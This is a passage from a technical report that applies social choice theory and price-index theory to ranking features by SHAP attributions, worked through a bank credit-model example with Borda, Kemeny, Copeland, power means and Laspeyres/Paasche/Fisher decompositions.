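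The case against independence is that the other features carry relevant information. Gerry Mackie makes this point about the 2000 US presidential election, where independence would make voters' opinions of Ralph Nader irrelevant to the order of Bush and Gore, although Nader was on the ballot. In an attribution table, if twenty features rank between income and debt on one input and none do on another, the gap between income and debt is probably larger on the first input.

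Duplicated features are a more serious problem. Suppose the bank records income twice and the model uses both copies equally. In group A, each copy gets half of income's 6 points, so debt, with 5, moves to the top. A rule that compares only two columns at a time can't account for the fact that both copies represent income.

Interactions between features don't count against independence in the same way, because the SHAP formula has already divided them among the columns. But they do affect what a comparison means. If income has a high attribution only because it gets half of an interaction with postcode, its place relative to debt depends on postcode, even under a rule that doesn't use the postcode column. If only ranks are available, independence seems to me the condition to give up, and the three best-known rules all give it up.

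### Borda, Copeland and Kemeny

Borda's rule gives a feature no points for each input that ranks it last, one point for each that ranks it second to last, and so on, and orders the features by their totals. Copeland's rule scores each feature by the number of features it outranks on most inputs minus the number that outrank it on most inputs. *A difficulty ranking approach to personalization in E-learning* (2019) recommends Copeland's rule as quick to compute and easy to explain to users. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking, out of all possible ones, that disagrees least with the inputs' rankings. Each pair of features that an input orders the other way counts as one disagreement.

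All three rules give ties when the groups are equal in size, so suppose that groups A, B and C make up 25%, 40% and 35% of the bank's applicants. Income then ranks above debt for 60% of applicants, debt above postcode for 65%, and postcode above income for 75%, which is still a cycle. Then suppose the bank revises its postcode term, and postcode's attribution in group B falls from 3 points to 0.5, below income's 1 point, while all attributions to income and debt stay the same.

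| Rule | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | postcode, debt, income | income, debt, postcode |
| Kemeny | debt, postcode, income | income, debt, postcode |
| Copeland | three-way tie | income, debt, postcode |

Income was below debt or level with it before the revision, and is above it afterwards. All three rules therefore violate independence.

The rules also resolve the original cycle differently. Kemeny's rule overrides the smallest majority, the 60% who rank income above debt. Borda's rule gives postcode 110 points per 100 applicants, debt 105 and income 85, so postcode comes first even though 65% rank debt above it. According to *Consistent ranking*, such differences arise because Borda's rule treats a gap of several places as a stronger preference than a gap of one, whereas Kemeny's ignores the distance between alternatives. But counting places is a crude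 way to measure the size of a gap. In group C, postcode leads income by 1 point and income leads debt by 5, yet Borda's rule counts both gaps as one place.

The number of points each place earns is also somewhat arbitrary. Chatterjee and colleagues merge the rankings that several explanation methods give for one input. They use the squared inverse of the rank, so first place is worth 1, second ¼ and third ⅑. They also weight each method by its complexity, faithfulness and stability, and a weighted sum was among the procedures that did best across their five datasets. With equal weight for every applicant, the same points would put debt first in the bank's table, with 50.1 per 100 applicants, ahead of postcode with 47.8, whereas Borda's points put postcode ahead of debt.

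Merging rankings from different methods is easier in one respect than merging rankings from different inputs. SHAP, LIME and Anchor can all be used to explain the same prediction, so one can treat their disagreements as errors and trust the better methods more. When two applicants have different rankings, however, both can be correct. Colombo and colleagues mention a common argument for Kemeny's rule, which is that, under a standard statistical model, it finds the most likely true ranking if each observed ranking is a noisy copy of it. This argument is weaker for the bank's groups, because their rankings differ not through noise but because the model really does rely more on debt for group B than for group A.

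Ranks protect against extreme rows. Colombo and colleagues simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks and replaced the scores on some tasks with scores in the reverse order. The ranking by average score was badly wrong after they had corrupted 2, 3 or 5 tasks, depending on how clearly the systems differed. The ranking from applying Borda's rule within each task and then across tasks was badly wrong only after they had corrupted 10 or 11. The test favoured ranks, because the corrupted scores could be spaced much further apart than the genuine ones, and averages do worst under those conditions. An attribution table with a few very large, unreliable values would present a similar problem.

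Computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard in general. The difficulty comes from the number of features, since the inputs affect the computation only through the majority counts. A computer can check all 3.6 million orders of ten features, but not all the orders of a hundred. Colombo and colleagues approximate the Kemeny ranking with Borda's rule, whose ranking never has more than five times the minimum number of disagreements. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), a study of language models that evaluate one another, points out that Kemeny's rule also works on incomplete rankings. This is useful for text, where a LIME explanation may list only six words.

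### Majorities or subgroups

Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved that if a rule always puts a feature first when it beats every other feature in majority comparisons, it will sometimes pick the same top feature for two subgroups but a different one for the whole population. A bank using such a rule could find that debt comes first in each of its two branches but not in the bank as a whole, though most people would expect it to come first there too.

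Suppose the first branch has 100 applicants in the proportions above, with 25 in group A, 40 in group B and 35 in group C. Kemeny's rule puts debt first. The second branch also has 100 applicants, of whom 55 rank debt, income, postcode and 45 rank income, debt, postcode, so debt comes first there too. But across both branches, 105 of the 200 applicants rank income above debt (60 in the first branch and 45 in the second), and 125 rank income above postcode (25 and 100). A majority therefore prefers income to each of the other features, so Kemeny's rule must put it first.

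A rule that chose a different feature in the first branch wouldn't help, because in a cycle a majority ranks some other feature above whichever one is chosen. One can always build a second branch where the chosen feature wins by a margin too small to make up for its defeat in the first.

Borda's rule avoids the problem because its points add up across branches. Over the whole bank, debt gets 260 points, income 230 and postcode 110. The drawback is that debt comes first although a majority ranks income above it. Young and Levenglick cite an earlier theorem that if a rule for choosing the top feature treats voters alike and alternatives alike, and respects agreement between subgroups, it must award points by position, as Borda's does.

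A rule can have both properties if we compare complete rankings and require only that when two subgroups have the same ranking from top to bottom, the whole population has it too. Kemeny's rule meets this requirement. The branches above don't violate it, because Kemeny's rule ranks them differently, with debt, postcode, income in one and debt, income, postcode in the other. Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny's is the only rule that meets this requirement, treats alternatives alike and respects majorities. Copeland's rule fails the requirement. It ties all three features in the first branch, which is compatible with the order in the second, but it reverses income and debt when the branches merge.

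| Property | Borda | Copeland | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows unanimous inputs | yes | yes | yes |
| Puts first a feature that beats every other | no | yes | yes |
| Keeps a top feature that two subgroups share | yes | no | no |
| Keeps a whole ranking that two subgroups share | yes | no | yes |
| Satisfies independence | no | no | no |

Borda's rule seems safer for an overseer who combines regional rankings. Under Kemeny's rule, the same feature could come first in every regional ranking while a different one comes first in the national ranking. Kemeny's rule makes more sense for someone who has the full table and wants to justify each place in the ranking by a majority wherever possible.

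### When cycles cannot occur

Some tables have no cycles, so the conflict never arises. If more than half the inputs share the same ranking, for example, every majority comparison agrees with that ranking. Less agreement can also be enough. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters produces no cycle if their preferences are what economists call single-peaked, meaning that the alternatives can be placed along one line so that each voter likes them less and less on either side of a favourite.

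Features sometimes have an order of this kind. For example, a model might predict a patient's risk from blood pressure one, two, three and four days ago. If every patient has one day that matters most, and the other days matter less the further they are from it, majority comparisons give a consistent ranking. Income, debt and postcode have no such order, because it would require that no input ranks the middle feature last, and in the bank's table each feature comes last in one group.

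For a linear model, each interventional SHAP value is the feature's coefficient times its deviation from the mean. If the features are jointly normal, one feature outranks another on more than half the population exactly when its coefficient times its standard deviation is larger in absolute value. The majorities then follow the order of these absolute values, so a linear model can also be free of cycles.

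The condition on distributions matters because cycles can arise even without interactions or correlations. Suppose the absolute attributions to income are 2, 4 or 9, those to debt 1, 6 or 8, and those to postcode 3, 5 or 7, with each value equally likely and the three attributions independent. Income then outranks debt on 5/9 of inputs, debt outranks postcode on 5/9, and postcode outranks income on 5/9. Columns in real datasets do have distributions of different shapes, as capital gain and working hours did in the Adult dataset.

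There seems to be no published count of how often cycles occur in real attribution tables. As a rough comparison, if three inputs ranked three features at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings would produce a cycle, or about 6%. Real features often differ so much in importance that most inputs agree on their order, so I expect cycles mainly among features with similar scores. Anyone with an attribution table could check for cycles by taking one majority count for each pair of features.

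### Measuring the cyclic part

A count of cycles doesn't show how much they matter. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, developed a method, now known as HodgeRank, that measures how far a set of comparisons departs from any ranking. Let $Y_{ij}$ be the share of inputs that rank feature $i$ above feature $j$ minus the share that rank $j$ above $i$. The method looks for one score per feature such that the differences between scores match these margins as closely as possible:

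$$\min_s \sum_{i<j}\bigl(s_i-s_j-Y_{ij}\bigr)^2$$

The scores give a global ranking but can't reproduce the cyclic part of the data. Jiang and colleagues conclude that if this part is large, the data have no reasonable global ranking. When every input ranks every feature, each score is the feature's average margin, $s_i=\frac1d\sum_j Y_{ij}$, and the ranking is the same as Borda's.

With groups of 25%, 40% and 35%, the bank's margins are 0.20 for income over debt, 0.30 for debt over postcode and 0.50 for postcode over income. If each margin were the difference between two features' scores, the margins around this loop would add up to zero, but they add up to 1. The best-fitting scores are 0.07 for postcode, 0.03 for debt and −0.10 for income, and they leave 88% of the total squared margin unexplained. After the revision to the postcode term, the unexplained share is only 6%. Borda's rule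 produces a ranking in both cases, so an overseer who saw only the ranking would not know that the first one was a poor summary of the margins.

The method can also locate the inconsistency by adding up the margins around every set of three features. Jiang and colleagues compare this to asking many gourmets to rank foods. The gourmets may have no consistent order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but still agree that everything in the second group is better than everything in the first. A display of features could likewise show tiers, and leave the features in a tier unordered where their margins form a cycle. Finding the scores takes little computation, but a full analysis of the cycles takes much longer when there are many features.

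### Keeping more than one ranking

If a table is mostly cyclic, it may be better not to merge it into a single ranking at all. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, group inputs with similar rankings and report one explanation per group. Their method, GAM, first divides each absolute attribution by its row's total. It then measures the distance between two inputs by going through the pairs of features that they order differently:

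$$\text{distance}=\sum_{\substack{i<j\\ \text{order differs}}} w_i w_j,\qquad w_i=a_i b_i$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are feature $i$'s shares on the two inputs, so swapping two features that matter on both inputs counts for more than swapping two minor ones. A clustering algorithm then sorts the inputs into $K$ groups. Each group takes the explanation of its most central member, which is a real input rather than an average.

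For the bank's table with equal groups, the formula gives a distance of 0.015 between groups A and B, 0.010 between A and C, and 0.016 between B and C. With $K=3$, GAM would return the three original rankings, and with $K=2$ it would put A and C together. With $K=1$, it would report group A's ranking for the whole bank. One applicant's explanation would then represent everyone's, but that applicant would not be a dictator in Arrow's sense, because a different table would have led to a different choice.

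Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on artificial data in which one feature determined the correct answer for some inputs and a second feature did so for the rest. When the two kinds of input were equally common, GAM split 2,000 test inputs into groups of 953 and 1,047, and each group's explanation gave at least 93% of the weight to the right feature. When the mix was 75% to 25%, GAM's groups contained 72% and 28% of the inputs. On a mushroom dataset, GAM produced three explanations with nearly the same top features, so a single ranking would have left out little.

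The distance can mislead when explanations are sparse. If one applicant's explanation gives all the weight to income and another's gives it all to postcode, every product $a_i b_i$ is zero, and so is the distance. GAM would then treat the two applicants as identical, even though their explanations have nothing in common.

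## Does using the sizes of attributions remove the conflict?

A majority cycle cannot arise when each feature gets a score from its own column, because numbers always have an order. The mean absolute rule gives income 5, postcode 4.33 and debt 4, even though majority votes on the underlying rankings form a cycle. The rule also meets Arrow's conditions, restated for tables of numbers. It handles any table, ranks one feature above another when every explanation does, has no dictator, and compares income with debt using only the income and debt columns.

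Using the sizes of attributions therefore removes the conflict, but only if 6 points on one input mean the same as 6 points on another. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that sizes do not help at all without this comparability. His result and the theorems that follow come from economics and mathematics, and this report applies them to attributions.

### Sizes without a common scale

Sen replaced each voter's ranking with numbers for how much the voter values each alternative. If each voter's numbers have their own zero and unit, multiplying one voter's numbers by a positive constant or adding a constant to them must not change the group's ranking.

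*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) shows that such numbers are no more useful than rankings. In group C, income has 8 points and debt has 3. Multiplying both by 0.02 and adding 0.94 turns them into 1.10 and 1.00, so a lead of 5 becomes a lead of 0.10. A similar step can turn any lead into any other lead in the same direction. Independence also prevents the rule from judging the gap against the row's other attributions. As *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) points out, comparing differences takes at least three numbers, and independence leaves only two per row. Only their order remains, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

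In *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, Muandet (2022) proves the same result for machine learning. The voters are environments, such as hospitals with their own patient data, and the alternatives are candidate models. Each environment scores the models by their error. If there are at least three environments, and each has its own zero and unit for error, the only algorithm that meets the other conditions picks the model with the lowest error in one environment and ignores the other environments. Muandet concludes that no rational algorithm can learn across varied environments, but this depends on errors not being comparable across environments. Ordinary training on pooled data treats them as comparable, because it adds up errors from every source.

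### Do attributions have a common scale?

SHAP values for one output of one model all use the same unit and the same zero point. For every applicant, a value of 6 means six points of credit score, and a value of 0 means that the feature contributed nothing on balance. Multiplying group C's row by 0.02 while leaving the other rows alone would therefore misreport what the model did.

Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* describes a similar case in environmental policy. Phosphorus and nitrogen both over-fertilise lakes and soil. A kilotonne of phosphorus does about as much damage as ten kilotonnes of nitrogen, so one can convert both into phosphorus equivalents and add them. Attributions to a single output need no such conversion, because they are already in the same unit.

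That unit depends on which output one explains, however. Many classifiers first compute log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and then convert them into the probability $p$. Suppose a model predicts default. Half of all applicants have a low income, which raises the log-odds by 1, and the other half have a high income, which lowers them by 1. One applicant in ten, regardless of income, has been bankrupt recently, which adds 8. The mean absolute SHAP values are:

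| Output explained | Income | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Probability | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Bankruptcy ranks first in log-odds, but income ranks first in probability. A bankruptcy raises the risk of default from 27% or 73% to almost 100%. Probability can't exceed 100%, so most of the 8 that bankruptcy adds to the log-odds has almost no effect on it.

In this example, the two features rank in the same order for each applicant on both scales, so only the sizes cause the reversal. Discarding the sizes and keeping the ranks would not solve the problem, because ranks can also differ between scales. If income moved the log-odds by 0.7 instead of 1, then for the nine applicants in ten without a bankruptcy it would rank second in log-odds (0.7 against 0.8) and first in probability (0.16 against at most 0.06).

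Probability and log-odds are both valid scales. A bank has a reason to explain probabilities if it estimates its losses by multiplying the probability of default by the size of the loan. A developer who wants to see how the model combines its features may prefer log-odds, because this model simply adds them up on that scale.

Another objection is that a shared unit does not make every point equally important. With a cutoff of 55, a single point can change the decision for an applicant who scores 54.5 but not for one who scores 30. A bank that cares mainly about decisions could explain the decision itself, coded as 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. That would also give every row a common unit, but it might produce yet another ranking.

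Comparisons across models are harder. Two versions of a credit model may report scores on different scales, and there may be no known way to convert between attributions to the activations in two layers of a neural network. Measuring both layers by their effect on the final output would put them on a common scale. A common alternative is to normalise each set of values, for instance by dividing by the largest. Welsch objects to this for comparisons over time, because the largest value, the mean and the standard deviation can all change when new data arrive. Fixed reference values avoid this problem, but the choice of values is always somewhat arbitrary.

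### When every row has its own unit

Suppose the bank scored groups A, B and C with three different models, and nobody knew how to convert one model's points into another's. Each row could then be multiplied by its own constant, but adding a constant would not be allowed, because zero would still mean no contribution. This is less severe than the case Sen considered, which allowed both.

Pollution indices have the same problem. In Welsch's example, Dutch sulphur dioxide pollution fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare between 1980 and 1985, while phosphorus pollution rose from 306 to 310 kilotonnes. The average of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255. But if we convert the phosphorus to the equivalent amount of nitrogen, 3,060 and 3,100 kilotonnes, the average rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers' product, falls in both cases.

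Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, show that this is no accident. If the variables are positive and each has its own unit, a continuous index that rises with every variable must be a geometric mean, possibly with weights. For a feature with attributions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and equal weights, it is

$$G=(a_1a_2\cdots a_n)^{1/n}.$$

Multiplying one row by 10 multiplies every feature's score by $10^{1/n}$, so the ranking stays the same. In the bank's table, debt comes first with 3.91, followed by income with 3.63 and postcode with 3.00. Debt has the lowest average of the three, but it never falls below 3 points, whereas income and postcode each fall to 1 in one group.

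This score is flawed because a single zero attribution makes the whole score zero. A feature that moves 9,999 applicants' scores by 50 points but has no effect on the last applicant's would tie with a feature the model never uses. Zeros are common in attribution tables, especially in sparse ones such as LIME's. Adding 1 to every attribution before multiplying avoids the zeros, but the ranking then depends on the unit again. Income ranks first if the bank records attributions in points, and debt ranks first if it records them in hundredths of a point.

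Other rules that satisfy independence can't avoid the problem either. Suppose income has attributions of 0 and 1 on two inputs, and debt has 1 and 0. A rule that treats inputs alike and features alike must tie income and debt. Multiplying the first input's attributions by 2 changes debt's to 2 and 0 but leaves income's unchanged, so a feature with 2 and 0 must also tie with income. A feature with 1 and 0 therefore ties with one that has 2 and 0, even though the second is larger on one input and equal on the other.

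Averaging shares avoids this problem by giving up independence. Dividing each row by its total removes the row's unit, and a zero causes no special difficulty. In the bank's table, this rule ranks debt just ahead of income. Suppose the bank adds a fourth feature, years as a customer, as a separate term in the model. Its attribution is 8 in group B and zero in the other groups, and the other features' attributions don't change.

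| | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Share in group A | 6/12 | 5/12 |
| Share in group B, before | 1/8 | 4/8 |
| Share in group B, after | 1/16 | 4/16 |
| Share in group C | 8/20 | 3/20 |
| Average share, before | 0.342 | 0.356 |
| Average share, after | 0.321 | 0.272 |

Income overtakes debt because the new feature halves all the shares in group B, where debt was strongest. The model still uses both features as it did before, and under the mean absolute rule income stays at 5 and debt at 4.

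### When adding up is the only option

If the rows do share a unit, many rules meet Arrow's conditions, and the next question is whether anything favours the mean absolute rule over the others. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that a rule must rank alternatives by their sums if it satisfies four conditions. For attributions, these are:

- The order of two features depends only on the numbers in their two columns.
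- If a feature's attribution is at least as large as another's on every input, and larger on one, it ranks higher.
- Swapping inputs does not change the ranking.
- The ranking does not change when someone adds a constant to one row, or multiplies the whole table by a positive constant.

The proof shows that two columns with equal sums must tie. To compare income with debt in the bank's table, we first add 1 to debt in each group, so that both columns sum to 15. Swapping inputs makes no difference, so we can sort each column. By the last condition, we can then subtract the smaller number from both entries in each position, and repeat the process.

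| Step | Income | Debt plus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6, 1, 8 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Sort | 1, 6, 8 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Subtract the smaller entry | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Sort | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 3 |
| Subtract the smaller entry | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Sort | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The columns are now identical, so income ties with a version of debt that is 1 point higher in every row. That version ranks above the real debt column, so income does too. None of these steps makes a number negative, so the argument also works for absolute attributions.

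The last condition is the questionable one. It implies that a lead of 2 points counts the same whether the attributions are 2 and 0 or 9 and 7. This makes sense if each row has an arbitrary zero, but absolute attributions have a real one. Even in economics, Maskin calls this basis for comparison "somewhat arbitrary" in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*. He derives the sum from a weaker condition, which only allows adding the same constant to the whole table, along with continuity and a requirement that inputs where two features have equal attributions do not affect the order of those features. But a real zero rules out adding even a common constant.

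Blackorby and Bossert report that if the only permitted change is a common change of unit, Maskin's other conditions allow a family of rules, not just the sum. For non-negative numbers and at least three inputs, these rules rank by the sum of $a_i^p$ for some $p>0$. The mean absolute rule is the case $p=1$.

### Scores that branches can combine

We can also narrow down the rules by requiring that the bank's head office be able to compute each global score from the branches' scores and the number of applicants at each branch. This requirement, called subgroup consistency, matters when branches can't share individual records.

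The median does not have it. On the other hand, it does satisfy Arrow's conditions when sizes are comparable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows for voters who grade candidates on a shared scale. Suppose three branches have three applicants each, with these absolute attributions:

| Branch | Income | Median | Debt | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1, 3, 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 9 | 2 |
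| Centre | 4, 6, 6 | 6 | 4, 5, 9 | 5 |
| South | 7, 9, 9 | 9 | 7, 8, 9 | 8 |
| Whole bank | | 6 | | 7 |

Income has the higher median in every branch, but debt has the higher median across the whole bank. Head office could not work this out from the branch medians, because they do not show that debt has a 9 in every branch.

In 1930, Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo independently found all the rules that have this property and meet a few mild conditions. The score must lie between the smallest and the largest attribution, the order of the inputs must not matter, and raising any attribution must raise the score. They stated subgroup consistency in a slightly different form, which Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, calls decomposability. It requires that replacing every attribution in a branch with the branch's score leaves the global score unchanged. The score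 must then be a quasi-arithmetic mean:

$$M(a_1,\dots,a_n)=g^{-1}\!\left(\frac{g(a_1)+\dots+g(a_n)}{n}\right)$$

Here $g$ is a continuous function that always increases or always decreases. The rule applies $g$ to each attribution, averages the results and applies the inverse of $g$ to that average. To combine branches, head office applies $g$ to each branch's score and takes an average weighted by branch size.

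To see why no other rule works, suppose all attributions lie between 0 and 10. A group of only 0s and 10s can have a score of 6 with the right proportion of 10s. The replacement property lets us exchange 6s for such a mixture without changing the global score. Exchanging every other attribution in the same way leaves a column of 0s and 10s, whose score depends only on its overall proportion of 10s. That proportion is the average of the proportions for the individual attributions, so $g(a)$ is the proportion of 10s in the mixture that replaces $a$. The difficult part is to show that these mixtures leave no gaps between scores. The original theorem assumed continuity to rule out gaps, but Kiss and Shulman (2026) proved in *N-ary quasi-arithmetic means and families without regularity* that the other conditions are enough.

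The maximum also lets branches combine their scores, since the bank's maximum is the largest of the branch maxima. The theorem doesn't cover it because raising one applicant's attribution from 2 to 3 doesn't change the maximum if another applicant's is 9.

### The exponent

Many choices of $g$ make the ranking depend on the unit. Adding 1 and multiplying, for example, amounts to using $g(a)=\log(1+a)$, and this is why income and debt changed places when the bank switched to hundredths of a point. To rule this out, one can require that multiplying all attributions by a constant multiplies the score by the same constant. For positive attributions, this leaves only the power means, a family that researchers have also used for circuits in language models:

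$$M_p=\left(\frac{a_1^p+\dots+a_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

As $p$ approaches zero, $M_p$ approaches the geometric mean, and as $p$ grows, it approaches the maximum. If some attributions are zero, $p$ must be positive, because otherwise a single zero again determines the score. Requiring subgroup consistency therefore gives the same family that Blackorby and Bossert report for a common change of unit, and neither requirement determines $p$.

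The exponent makes a large difference to the bank's table:

| $p$ | Income | Debt | Postcode | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 3.63 | 3.91 | 3.00 | debt, income, postcode |
| 0.5 | 4.38 | 3.96 | 3.65 | income, debt, postcode |
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.33 | income, postcode, debt |
| 2 | 5.80 | 4.08 | 5.51 | income, postcode, debt |
| 3 | 6.24 | 4.16 | 6.32 | postcode, income, debt |

Every feature ranks first for some exponent. As the exponent rises, debt's score hardly changes, because its attributions are similar in all three groups. Postcode's score more than doubles, because the 9 points in group C come to dominate it. Raising the exponent shifts the ranking from features with a moderate effect on nearly everyone towards features with a large effect on a few people.

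One way to choose $p$ is to ask whether the lead of 2 points matters more at the bottom of the scale or at the top. With $p=1$, going from 0 to 2 adds as much to the sum as going from 7 to 9. With $p=2$, the first step adds 4 and the second adds 32. With $p=0.5$, the first adds 1.41 and the second adds 0.35. An auditor who suspects redlining therefore has a reason to prefer a high exponent, while someone who wants to describe how the model treats most applicants would do better with a low one.

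The mean absolute rule also involves a choice about how to weigh effects, though it may look like a neutral compromise. It gives the same score to a feature that moves three applicants by 5 points each and to one that moves a single applicant by 15 and the others not at all. Welsch similarly criticizes averaging pollutants because a large enough improvement in one can offset any amount of damage from another.

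Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, distinguish a meaningful conclusion, which does not depend on arbitrary choices of scale, from a useful one, which helps with the decision at hand. When attributions share a unit, every power mean with a positive exponent $p$ gives a meaningful ranking, so the choice among them can only be based on the purpose of the ranking. The bank could put any of its three features first by choosing $p$ after computing the table, so it should fix $p$ beforehand.

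## Can a change in global importance be divided between the model and the population?

Suppose the bank settles on the mean absolute rule and computes debt's global score every year. The score rises from 4 to 4.4, and the bank wants to know whether the model relies more on debt or whether different people are applying. The bank has retrained the model since last year, and more people now apply online instead of in a branch:

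| | Share last year | Share this year | Average attribution last year | Average attribution this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Branch | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6 | 6 |

The mean absolute rule has subgroup consistency, so the global score is each segment's share times its average absolute attribution, summed over the segments. The score was 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 last year and is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4 this year.

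Spending has the same form, with quantities in place of shares and prices in place of attributions. Economists use a price index to work out how much of a change in spending comes from prices. Diewert (1993), in *The Early History of Price Index Research*, traces the idea to William Fleetwood, an English bishop. In 1707 Fleetwood compared an Oxford student's cost of living with that of a student in 1460 by pricing the same wheat, beer and cloth at both dates. The application to attributions is this report's own, since the economists wrote about prices and quantities.

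### Two models and two populations

The bank can separate the two causes by running each year's model on each year's applicants. If attributions within each segment depend only on the model, debt's global scores are:

| | Last year's applicants | This year's applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 4 | 2.8 |
| This year's model | 5 | 4.4 |

Among last year's applicants, retraining raises the score from 4 to 5, or by a factor of 1.25. This is the Laspeyres index, which weights prices by the old quantities. Among this year's applicants, retraining raises the score from 2.8 to 4.4, or by a factor of 1.57. This is the Paasche index, which uses the new quantities. It is larger because retraining changed only the online attributions, and most applicants are now online. The economist Irving Fisher recommended the geometric mean of the two, which is 1.40. With $a_k$ and $s_k$ for last year's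 attribution and share in segment $k$, and $a'_k$ and $s'_k$ for this year's, the three indexes are

$$P_L=\frac{\sum_k s_k a'_k}{\sum_k s_k a_k},\qquad P_P=\frac{\sum_k s'_k a'_k}{\sum_k s'_k a_k},\qquad P_F=\sqrt{P_L P_P}.$$

Exchanging the roles of shares and attributions gives the population effect, which is 0.70 under last year's model, 0.88 under this year's, and 0.78 by Fisher's formula. All three methods show that the model relies more on debt and that the new mix of applicants lowers the score, but the amounts differ.

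The bank also has to combine figures that multiply to the actual change in the score, a rise of 10%. Using last year's weights for both effects gives 1.25 × 0.70 = 0.875, a fall of 12.5%. The bank has to pair a Laspeyres model effect with a Paasche population effect, which gives 1.25 × 0.88 = 1.10. Fisher's two figures also multiply to 1.10.

Comparing 4.4 with 4 directly amounts to using another index, the ratio of average prices, which Drobisch proposed in 1871. *The Axiomatic or Test Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) reports that Laspeyres objected to this ratio because it can change when every price stays the same. A bank that treats any rise in a global score as a change in its model makes the mistake Laspeyres objected to.

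The four scores are comparable only if the SHAP calculation fills in missing features from the same applicants every time. In a linear model, for example, filling them in from this year's applicants instead changes the average from which every attribution is measured. The bank would then mistake a change in its reference data for a change in the model.

### Fisher's tests

In 1922 Fisher compared a very large number of index formulas by checking which desirable properties, or tests, each one had. Balk (2008), in *Axioms, Tests, and Indices*, notes that most of the tests were older. The ones that matter most here are:

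| Test | For prices | For attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | If no price changes, the index is 1, whatever happens to quantities | If no segment's attribution changes, the model effect is 1, whatever happens to the shares |
| Time reversal | The index from period 2 back to period 1 is the reciprocal of the index from 1 to 2 | If everything returns to the start, the model effects multiply to 1 |
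| Circularity | The indexes from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 multiply to the index from 1 to 3 | Yearly model effects multiply to the effect over the whole period |
| Product | The price index times the quantity index equals the change in spending | The model effect times the population effect equals the change in the global score |
| Commensurability | Measuring a good in different units does not change the index | No natural counterpart, because a share of applicants has no unit to change |

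The Laspeyres index fails the time reversal test. Suppose that next year the bank goes back to the old model, and half of its applicants go back to the branches. With this year's shares as weights, the model effect of that step is 2.8/4.4 = 0.64. Multiplying it by the 1.25 from the year before gives 0.80. A display that multiplies yearly effects would show a 20% fall in the model's reliance on debt, although the model and the applicants are the same as at the start. This error is known as chain drift. The Dutch economist Pierson proposed the time reversal test in 1896, and suggested abandoning index numbers altogether because so many common formulas failed it.

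### Why no index passes every test

No formula can satisfy identity, circularity and the product test together. *An impossibility result*, a page in an online guide to price indexes, credits this theorem to Balk in 1995. Identity means that each effect is 1 when its own variable does not change, and the product test means that the two effects multiply to the change in the score. The theorem assumes circularity only for the model effect, but the population effect must then be circular too, because the change in the score is circular.

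The bank's numbers are enough to prove it. The bank could have moved from last year's situation to this year's in two steps, taken in either order.

- If it retrains the model before the applicants change, the score goes from 4 to 5 while the shares stay the same. The population effect is 1, so by the product test the model effect is 5/4 = 1.25. When the applicants then change, no attribution does, so the model effect of that step is 1. By circularity, the model effect over both steps is 1.25.
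- If the applicants change before the bank retrains the model, the model effect of the change in applicants is 1. Retraining then takes the score from 2.8 to 4.4 while the shares stay the same, so its model effect is 1.57. By circularity, the model effect over both steps is 1.57.

Both routes start and end at the same points, so a formula that uses only the data for those two dates can't give both answers.

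The answers would agree if 5 × 2.8 equalled 4 × 4.4, but the products are 14 and 17.6. They would agree for all data only if the global score were one number for the model times one number for the population. Wolfgang Eichhorn proved in 1978 that this is impossible. If there are at least two segments, no positive functions $c$ and $f$ satisfy

$$c(a)\,f(s)=\sum_k a_k s_k$$

for all positive $a$ and $s$. For shares, which add up to 1, the proof is very short. Setting every attribution to 1 makes the right-hand side 1 whatever the shares are, so $f$ must be constant. The global score could then never depend on the shares, but it does whenever two segments have different attributions.

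Balk's theorem depends on the identity test. Frisch (1930), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions Regarding the Form of an Index Number*, derived a formula that is circular and passes the product test but fails the identity test. It multiplies the change in total spending by a weighted geometric average of each good's price change divided by its quantity change, then takes the square root of the product. If last year's model stays in place while the applicants change, the model effect should be 1, but Frisch's formula with equal weights for the two segments gives 0.94, a 6% fall.

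Frisch also proved that no formula with partial derivatives can meet three other conditions together: it satisfies commensurability, its comparison of two periods through a third doesn't depend on which third period is used, and a single zero doesn't make it zero, infinite or undefined. In *Fisher's Tests Revisited*, Eichhorn (1976) dropped all such smoothness assumptions and considerably weakened Fisher's tests. He showed that the weakened tests still can't all hold together, although any smaller selection of them can. The bank can avoid Frisch's result because it has no reason to require commensurability. It can't avoid Balk's that way, because the proof above doesn't use commensurability.

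### Keeping a reference population

If the bank gives up the product test, it can measure every model on one fixed group of applicants. Joseph Lowe developed this idea in detail for prices in 1823, using a fixed basket of goods. With last year's applicants as the reference, the model effect is 1.25 by any route, and it returns to exactly 1 if the bank brings back the old model.

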